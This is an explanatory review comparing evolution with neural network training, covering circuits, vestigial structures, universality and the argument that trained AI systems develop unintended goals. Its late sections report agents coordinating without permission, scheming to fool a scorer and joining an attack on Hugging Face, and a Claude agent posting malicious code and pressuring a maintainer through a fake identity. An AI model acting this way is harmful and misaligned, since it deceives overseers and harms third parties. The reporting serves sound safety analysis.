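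In-context matching appeared first and dominated for a while. It coexisted with memory between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and memory eventually replaced it completely.

The two strategies competed in the first layer, where the attention heads have to look at the previous item in the sequence for matching and at the current item for the memory strategy. The second layer hardly changed when the network switched strategies. When Singh and colleagues put the finished network's second layer into earlier snapshots, the snapshots behaved much as before, except at the very start of training. Both strategies used the same second-layer heads to copy a label.

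This sharing helped in-context matching appear. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only matching could work, a new network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using memory. They also tried second layers from a network trained only on data suited to memory. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences worked, but earlier and later ones did not. In-context matching also failed to appear in networks where the memory strategy had already fully formed.

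Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model in which two mechanisms share some parts and compete over others. In this model, the faster mechanism wins permanently if it is also as good as the other in the long run. In-context matching was faster, but it had to match two different drawings of the same character, so the researchers made the drawings identical, and matching persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer, although in-context matching fades so slowly there that it had not completely disappeared even without the change.

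Olah's comparison with an ecosystem captures the competition, including the reuse of the loser's parts, but species do not share organs. His comparison with genes fits the second layer better, since one gene can contribute to several traits. The successful prediction came from a model of gradient descent and did not draw on ecology. Biology provided a useful hint, but the term "coopetition" comes from game theory.

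### Leftovers of training

Many animals have parts, such as the human tailbone, that make little sense without their history. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that networks may have such parts too. A structure that helped early in training, when the network's behaviour was simpler, may remain after the network stops using it. Other structures may be side effects that never had a use. Researchers who study only the finished model can easily mistake either kind for a working part, so Saphra recommends repeating an analysis on snapshots from earlier in training.

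A leftover structure can last only if training puts little pressure on it to disappear. Weight decay shrinks weights that do nothing to lower the loss, but it can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, a weight affected only by decay takes about 690,000 steps to halve, so an unused structure could easily remain when training ends.

In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of units in image networks that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers prevent these units from forming, even though the units look essential. She suggests they might be vestigial. The experiment shows that networks don't need them, but calling them vestigial also requires evidence that they were once useful.

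In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues intervened during training instead. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of its attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "ugly nests". This structure appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, and the model's grammar improved soon afterwards. Yet among models trained with different random seeds, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar, a reason to suspect it was not essential.

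The researchers added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalised attention between related words. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, without the added term in the loss. In the grammar test, the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
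| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

In the best-known experiment on the question, penalising the structure throughout training made the model worse at grammar, so the structure was useful and not a mere side effect or leftover. Encouraging it also did harm, while delaying it briefly helped slightly, although this advantage faded with longer training. Under the penalty, the loss began an earlier drop at about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the structure normally competes with another useful strategy. If the penalty lasted too long, the structure never formed properly, even after the penalty was removed.

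Speech recognition provides a clearer case of something left behind. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. After a switch from German to French, a model's accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about what it would get with scrambled audio. Its accuracy on French reached 93.6%, nearly matching the 93.7% of a model trained only on French.

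Even so, the lowest four of its 12 encoder layers remained more similar to a German model's than a French-only model's layers were. Across the experiments, models relearned their lost language 14% faster than models new to it, and replacing the earliest layers removed this advantage. So the traces came from a once useful ability and remained after it was lost. However, those layers still had to process French, and the model had learned French faster than a model starting from scratch. The German traces may have been helping, which would make them less like a vestigial structure such as the tailbone.

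Other uses of the idea are more speculative. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares two layers that make a model worse to the appendix and calls them "potentially once functional". It also suggests that they may be optimisation traps or sources of interference, which would not require them to have had an earlier function. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) followed features from a small model of Python code into a model that combined stories with Lua, another programming language. Most of the original features disappeared, but 481 persisted. Most of those concerned code, which the final model still had to handle, so a feature's survival is not enough to show that it is a leftover.

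### Testing a circuit without its history

Researchers can test what a circuit does without knowing how it developed. William Harvey showed in the seventeenth century that the heart circulates blood, long before anyone knew how hearts evolved. Nanda and colleagues likewise tested the circles in a finished network by removing them. Saphra accepts that some claims can be made without studying a network's history, and adds that causal claims require interventions, not just observation of training.

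She answers that removing a part can mislead. Suppose one unit always adds 5 to an output, a leftover from early training, and another unit has since learned to subtract 5. Removing the first unit makes the output wrong by 5, so it looks essential, although the network would work equally well without both units. A researcher could discover this without knowing the training history by removing both units, but only if they thought to test that pair. A large network has far too many combinations to test them all.

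*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing a handful of randomly chosen components from OLMo-2-1B, a language model with 272 components, substantially reduced its accuracy. A researcher who removes a proposed circuit therefore has to show that this does more damage than removing random components. Testing snapshots from earlier in training doesn't always help. The model was close to chance on several tasks for most of training, so removing a circuit could do little measurable harm. For example, its accuracy on addition was only 2% until the final phase, when it rose to 37%.

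The reply to Saphra seems right about what a part does now, provided that researchers use careful tests, but it doesn't explain why the part exists. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, blocking one of the first layer's contributions to the second cut accuracy on a test of the memory strategy from 98.7% to 57.5%, where chance was 50%. The network was clearly using its first layer, yet a network with only one layer can learn the same strategy. To find out why, the researchers examined the training history and found that in-context matching had used the same second-layer heads.

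Training history can also show whether a difference between networks lasts. Saphra and her colleagues found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into separate groups. One group might have been at an earlier stage, on its way to joining the other. Snapshots taken during training showed that models near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it, although some others moved to the better group.

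Biologists have to reconstruct evolutionary histories from fossils and living relatives, while AI developers can train a model again with one thing changed. But as Saphra told Quanta Magazine, companies rarely share intermediate snapshots of their models, and researchers can compare several training runs of a large model even less often.

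## Whether separately trained networks develop the same parts

Universality is the recurrence of the same parts in separately trained networks. If the same features and circuits form in every network that learns a similar task, a finding about one model also applies to the others. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, suggest that researchers could then compile a periodic table of circuits and look up the parts of each new model in it. If the parts instead depend mostly on accidents of training, every model needs its own study, and working out a circuit by hand is hardly worth the effort.

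Biologists have a similar argument about living things. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently, and such cases of convergent evolution suggest that some problems have only a few good solutions. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould emphasized the role of chance. He expected that replaying the "tape of life" from an early point would produce very different animals, probably without humans among them.

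Nobody can replay all of evolution, but biologists have replayed small parts of it with bacteria. Since 1988, Richard Lenski and his successors have kept twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one ancestor, in identical conditions. All twelve evolved larger cells and faster growth, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present, after about 31,500 generations. Neural network training is much easier to replay, since a developer only has to run it again with a different random seed.

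### Four things that could converge

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah compares the features that recur across networks to convergent evolution. He notes that the famous examples of convergent evolution are capabilities, such as flight, and he isn't surprised that networks share capabilities. A feature shared by two networks is more like a chemical that two species both use inside their bodies, and a shared circuit is more like a mutation that arose in both species.

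| What two networks share | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Behaviour: they give the same outputs | Everything inside |
| Representations: they treat the same inputs as similar | Which units respond to what |
| Features: they represent the same properties | How they compute them |
| Circuits: they carry out the same steps | Which units or heads carry out each step |

Evidence for one row doesn't establish the next. For example, many different pairs of weights applied in sequence give the same output. Two networks' representations can also match when none of their individual units do. Suppose a layer in one network has two units, so each picture is a point on a flat plot, and a second network has the same plot turned by 45 degrees. The distances between pictures are the same, but each unit in the second network responds to a mixture of what the first network's two units respond to.

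### Behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who gave the same noise to diffusion models with different architectures, including a transformer and a convolutional type called a UNet. The models produced nearly identical pictures. This happens because the distribution of pictures determines the best way to remove noise, and models that all come close to it will turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. The result is strong evidence that behaviour converges, but it doesn't show whether the transformer and the UNet work alike inside.

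Behaviour can also diverge where the training data provides little information. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier changed between runs. On new sentences of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

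McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to catch models that only compare words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although the words are the same. Scores on swaps like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in this test, so chance differences in training mattered mostly in the sixth. This seems to be because matching words usually gives the right answer on the ordinary test, so that test couldn't distinguish the models that relied on it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that the better and worse models on these sentences lie in separate basins of the loss landscape.

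Some differences between seeds are only luck, because a limited set of test questions happens to suit some runs better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates these from real differences by fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

| Standard deviation between runs | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
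|---|---|---|
| Measured on the test set | 0.80% | 2.24% |
| Estimated for unlimited new examples | 0.21% | 2.08% |

Chance accounted for most of the variation in the smaller model but less than half in the larger one. The range from 0% to 66.2% is much too wide to be due to chance.

The random seed can also determine whether a network learns to generalise. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liška and colleagues (2018) trained 5,000 networks of the same design and tested whether they could apply lookup tables in new combinations. Most failed, but a few generalised well.

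### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim of convergence. It argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are approaching a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, and pictures and captions correspond to those shadows.

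Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

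They also cite a more direct test called stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with a network trained on objects and another trained on places, and the combination still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised learner that distinguishes things that occur together from things that don't. After training, the similarity it assigns to two things a and b is, up to a constant,

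log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose that 1% of scenes contain snow, 1% contain skis and 0.5% contain both. The formula gives ln 50, or about 3.9. If every scene corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption, a learner that sees only the pictures and one that reads only the captions both arrive at 3.9. Real data doesn't meet this condition. Many captions fit the same picture, and some sentences, such as "I believe in free speech", are hard to draw.

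### What the similarity scores measure

The evidence for the hypothesis depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Some measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities between inputs and give unrelated networks higher scores when the layers are wide and the inputs are few. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

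To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeated the calculation many times. They counted only similarity above what shuffled data would normally produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare, so the difference in results may not reflect a difference between local and global structure.

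Even the overlap between neighbours looks weaker with more data. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures. At that scale, the nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between vision and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Under the same test, two vision models or two language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours.

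When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved alignment only up to a point. Recent language models, which do better on reasoning tests, did not align with vision as closely as the earlier trend predicted.

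Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that both criticisms partly reflect the methods used. In one family of language models, correcting for shuffled data changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layer in advance instead of taking the best one, the trend kept its direction. They also point out that looking for ten neighbours among millions of pictures tests much finer detail than looking for ten among a thousand, so they expect some fall in the overlap. They consider global convergence an open question.

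Broad agreement between vision and language models seems well established, and so does closer agreement between models of the same kind. The claim that all of them are converging on one representation of reality goes well beyond this evidence.

### Features and individual units

The evidence for shared features is strongest in vision. Olah reports that, besides curve detectors, every vision network he has studied has units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. In some of the largest networks, this feature seems to have split into several more specific ones, so even a universal feature may take a different form in a larger model.

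Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared units under favourable conditions, in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every unit's activation on 100 million tokens of text. For each unit in one copy, they found the unit in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it most closely. Such a large search will turn up some correlation by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of the other copy's units. They called a unit universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5 across the four copies.

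In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) qualified as universal, compared with about 4% in the small version. Most universal units were easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma just before the current token, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such units through training in five models. They appeared early, over 80% were still universal at later snapshots, and removing them substantially increased the loss.

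The 1.3% is low for networks with the same architecture and data, but it does not measure the share of features the networks have in common. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, a network can spread a feature over many units, as in the example of the turned plot, and a search for matching units would miss it. The result is better evidence against comparing networks unit by unit than against universal features.

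### One algorithm for modular addition or two

Modular addition is the best-studied case of circuits that might differ between networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock, and reports a second method, the Pizza.

Both methods are easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The Clock adds the angles of the two numbers. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock is at 90, so the sum is 390, which is a full turn plus 30, or one o'clock. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 12 + 1, these halfway points all lie on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the answer by the line. This fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross.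 A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one that always gives equal attention to the two numbers being added. On a clock with 59 hours, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the second network's outputs when they isolated a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The ordinary transformer behaved like a Clock. Gradually changing the strength of attention produced a sharp switch between the two algorithms. This suggests that a small change in design could lead to a different algorithm on the same data.

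Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers dispute this. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analysed all the units with the same frequency as a group, rather than one at a time. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in such a group, and the points formed the same flat disc, as expected for a Pizza. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a different shape, like the surface of a doughnut.

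McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a method common to all these networks. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network outputs the number that appears in every group. Similarly, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number below 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. McCracken and colleagues compare the differences between networks to differences between implementations of the same computer algorithm.

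The rebuttal seems right about the two published networks, since it examined the same weights. It also suggests that some reported differences between networks are differences in interpretation. McCracken and colleagues give another example, in which two research groups studied networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and described different algorithms. But networks that share an algorithm can still differ in their parts. Ding and colleagues found that the random starting weights largely determine which circles survive, and in the embryology study, different heads became induction heads in different seeds. Someone who has understood one network knows what kind of mechanism to look for in another, but still has to work out which parts carry it out.

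### Similar problems or details that wash out

Simon and colleagues mention two possible models for the similarities between networks. One is convergent evolution, in which similar problems lead to similar solutions. The other is renormalization, in which most of a system's details stop mattering at large scales.

A third possibility is that networks develop similar parts because they have much in common from the start. A bat's wing and a human arm contain the same bones because bats and humans inherited them from a common ancestor, so biologists don't count this as convergence. Similarly, many AI models train on overlapping text from the internet and use the same few architectures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may make models more alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion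 weights and found that trained models were less alike (a CKA of 0.612) than models with random weights (0.864). CKA can exaggerate similarity, but the result at least shows that a high score doesn't have to come from learning.

Random weights can make networks similar for a reason close to the physicist's explanation. The similarity a layer assigns to two inputs is a sum over its units, and when the units are random and independent, differences between seeds average out. With 100 times as many units, the differences are about a tenth as large. This similarity arises without training or a task, so convergent evolution does not explain it.

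A task with several equally good solutions, such as modular addition, where many sets of circles work, could distinguish between the two explanations. If networks converge only because a task favours one solution, networks trained from different seeds should keep learning different circles at any width. If differences in detail disappear as networks grow, wider networks should become more alike even though the task doesn't favour any one solution. The experiment would have to vary the width while keeping the architecture and data the same.

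Existing results are inconclusive. McCracken and colleagues report that one simple type of network with a single hidden layer uses every available frequency, so networks trained from different seeds can't differ in which frequencies they use. With another layer, or a learned representation of the numbers, the network uses only a few frequencies. Among the fine-tuned BERT models, the larger one varied more between seeds, the opposite of what we would expect if differences between seeds washed out with size. But fine-tuning is known to be unstable for that model, so this may be weak evidence about the effect of size. The rise in similarity that Huh and colleagues found fits either explanation, because the more capable models were usually also larger.

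## Arguing from human evolution to the goals of AI systems

The comparison between evolution and training has had most influence as an argument about what AI systems will want. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". "Want" is shorthand here. A system wants an outcome if it steers towards it in many different situations, whether or not it feels anything. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

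1. Natural selection shaped humans for one result, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sex, sweet food and friendship. These helped our ancestors to have surviving children, but people now use contraception and eat ice cream.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, since both adjust the inside of a system step by step according to its outward results.
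4. A trained AI system will therefore probably want things its trainers did not intend, even if it behaves well throughout training.

The book states the conclusion more strongly, calling an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it is trained. Human evolution alone can't support that claim, because a single case shows that such a process can miss its target but not how often it will.

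The second premise is about people's motives. Very few people try to have as many descendants as possible, and learning about natural selection doesn't make them start. Humans have reproduced successfully, with more than 8 billion now alive, but this doesn't contradict the premise. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers choose the data and the rewards, whereas nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks that if someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely have those traits, at least within the present range of human behaviour.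 If smart and friendly humans kept running the process carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, illustrates the analogy with dogs. People bred dogs to behave well around humans, so it makes little sense to fault dogs for not maximising their offspring. Judged by how they treat people, dogs turned out well. They have lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack without provocation. The post doesn't take this as a guarantee of good behaviour, because a superintelligent dog might decide to replace humanity with better owners.

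A staff member at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that selection controls only the traits it acts on. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, and nothing selected against being conspicuous to humans. Pug breeders selected for flat faces and also got breathing problems. Breeders also start with an animal whose traits they know, while AI developers have no such starting point.

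Pugs are the better example, because Lande's equation and its counterpart in training both allow for side effects like pugs' difficulty breathing. But breeders could see this difficulty and kept selecting for flat faces, so the problem comes partly from what they chose to reward. If breeding is the right comparison, developers will get roughly the behaviour they select for, plus side effects wherever they don't check, which is a milder forecast than the book's.

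### Concepts that a genome cannot hold

Natural selection also had much less control over the brain than gradient descent has over a network, because it had to work through Zador's genomic bottleneck. Until recently, no human had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could only favour people who liked things that tended to correlate with fitness, rather than people who cared about fitness itself.

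Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that human evolution shows roughly nothing about how hard it is to give an AI good values. He reasons that gradient descent works directly on the network's values and thinking, and that the network will presumably have a concept of human values while it trains. A language model can explain genetic fitness and describe what its developers want from it.

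Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but think it makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. The genome had so little room that the simplest way to make people look friendly was to make some of them really friendly. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without friendliness. They add that a model can understand a value without sharing it, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

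This reply is reasonable, but it changes the role of evolution in the argument. The original argument depends on training resembling evolution closely enough to miss its target in the same way, while the supplement's reply depends on the two differing enough that AI systems won't acquire human kindness by the same route. Both conditions can hold, but every difference between training and evolution makes the human case weaker evidence about AI. The supplement advises care with biological analogies and says that even simulated tribes of hunter-gatherers would not give AI systems recognisably human values.

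### Learning within a lifetime

Pope thinks the comparison matches the wrong parts. He divides learning into three levels:

| What the level does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system learns | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Brain activity | Activations |

Evolution changes the top level, while gradient descent changes the middle one. On this view, evolution is like a researcher revising training code, and training is like the learning a person does during their life.

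Pope argues that hunter-gatherers and modern people are the results of two separate training runs. In the usual story about ice cream, evolution trained humans to want gazelle meat and honey, and they behaved unexpectedly when they reached the modern world. In Pope's account, a modern child eats ice cream, an inborn circuit rewards the sugar and fat, and the child unsurprisingly comes to like ice cream more. He concludes that AI developers should follow the rule "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another trained network whose exact behaviour nobody knows.

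Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also prefer the comparison with human learning in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Someone who grows up in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree, so in this case you do get what you train for.

Pope's correction seems right, but it leaves a problem with the reward itself. The child learned exactly what was rewarded, but the reward responds to sugar and fat, which are only a stand-in for nutrition. Developers also use stand-ins, such as people's ratings and automatic scores, and a model can learn those perfectly and still do something nobody wanted.

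Human learning also differs from training. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that people don't learn and use what they have learned in separate periods, and that models train on text from the entire internet. Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that one could see evolution either as a training run or as the designer of a learning algorithm. He found both comparisons reasonable and used both, but said neither was "that great". Humans, for example, become experts with far less data than a network needs.

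The same division into levels also matters for the "sharp left turn", another evolutionary argument, which says that AI abilities may suddenly outpace developers' control, as human abilities once outpaced evolution's. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture. Most of what an individual learned used to disappear at death, and progress sped up once people could pass on substantial knowledge. A large AI model already accumulates what it learns during training, so Pope sees no similar obstacle whose removal would cause a sudden jump in abilities.

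### Which goals fit the training data

Another argument that AI systems will probably develop unintended goals doesn't rely on the comparison with evolution. Many different internal mechanisms would produce good behaviour in training, and most of them don't resemble what the developers had in mind. According to this argument, training will therefore probably produce a mechanism the developers didn't intend.

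Counting possibilities in this way would also imply that networks rarely generalize correctly. Suppose a network learns from three examples that 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 6. The rule "double the number" fits, but so do infinitely many others, such as 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which gives 14 for an input of 4. Yet networks tend to learn simple functions rather than a random one that fits. One explanation, from singular learning theory, is that simple solutions occupy a larger volume of weight space. If training picked a mechanism at random, it would be hard to explain why RLHF works.

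Whether this preference for simplicity helps depends on which goal is simple and on how accurate the rewards are. Suppose raters choose the correct answer in 95 cases out of 100 and a flattering wrong one in the other 5. A model that always gives the correct answer matches 95 of the ratings, while one that gives whatever the rater will prefer matches all 100. The unintended goal therefore fits the data better, even if the intended one is simpler. Simplicity for a network is also not the same as simplicity for a person. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues showed that image networks often rely on patterns that help to predict the label but are meaningless to people.

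The book also suggests that an AI's preferences "might be chaotic enough" to differ between two training runs. The evidence on universality only partly supports this. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT agreed closely on familiar kinds of sentence and diverged widely only on one unfamiliar kind, where the training data didn't determine the answer. Training data may well not determine what a model does with an opportunity to seize power either.

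### Whether the argument can be tested

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions that current models could contradict. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers trained it to seem friendly, so its behaviour shows little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They argue that without specific evidence of a plot, a plot is implausible in both cases.

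Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence online, including models that blackmailed people in test scenarios, cheated on programming tasks or encouraged users' delusions. They say these cases fit a theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are distinctly human, and also rare. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but it does less to answer the worry that AI could be disastrous. As a commenter on their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous too.

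Other commenters defended arguments from logic because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That is possible, but it makes claims about those systems, which matter most, harder to test. One example is the claim that good behaviour is "vanishingly unlikely" to last once AI systems become powerful. The weaker claim that models sometimes pursue things their trainers didn't intend can be tested now.

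### The case without evolution

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated the central difficulty on the Dwarkesh Podcast without mentioning genes. Developers can't give an AI a real chance to take over, watch what it does and then correct the weights. They have to train it in other situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *natural selection vs gradient descent* uses evolution as one of several illustrations of the general point that a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal.

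In his 2023 interview, Christiano described two ways this could go wrong. A model might learn to seek high reward in general, then learn that deceiving people or taking control of the scoring earns more. Or it might develop an unrelated goal, behave well because it detects that it is in training, and stop behaving well once it has no reason to continue. He thought the first would probably appear earlier.

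An incident in July 2026 resembles the first. OpenAI had set AI agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible by mistake, and had meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had set up without permission. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

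OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

This is direct evidence that trained systems can pursue something their developers did not intend, in ways that considerably harm others, but it is weaker evidence for the argument from evolution. The agents' aim stayed close to what training rewards, a passing score, so the case fits the view that systems learn to pursue what is rewarded at least as well as the view that they learn goals other than the ones they were trained for. Reward doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, although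 recruiters often picked those with little left to lose. Either explanation would have to show how the behaviour arose during training, which Wijk and colleagues did not investigate.

A second case from 2026 bears on Pope's point about concepts. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project, then created a false identity to pressure a human maintainer who stood in its way. When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. So a model can have the relevant concept without acting on it, as Yudkowsky and Soares argued, although newer Claude models attacked less often.

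A preference for the breeding analogy does not imply much optimism either. In November 2026 Christiano, then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. The reasons Field reports from the lectures concern current training methods, which reward models for high scores rather than for helping people.

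## Anatomy and neuroscience as models for studying trained networks

To find out how a behaviour arises in a particular model, interpretability researchers have to look inside it, and most of their methods have counterparts in the life sciences. They describe a network's parts, as anatomists do when they cut bodies open. Like neuroscientists studying brain cells, they also record the activity of a network's units, disable or stimulate some of them to see what changes, and compare one network with another.

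### Recording, removing and comparing

In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel described brain cells that respond best to an edge in one particular place. Neuroscientists often characterise a cell by the stimulus that makes it respond most strongly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews the same approach for image networks, where a computer can adjust the pixels of a picture until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Units in early layers respond most strongly to edges, those in later layers to textures and those in the last layers to whole objects, which is roughly the order in the brain's visual system. Some units in the middle layers respond most strongly to patterns that nobody can describe in words.

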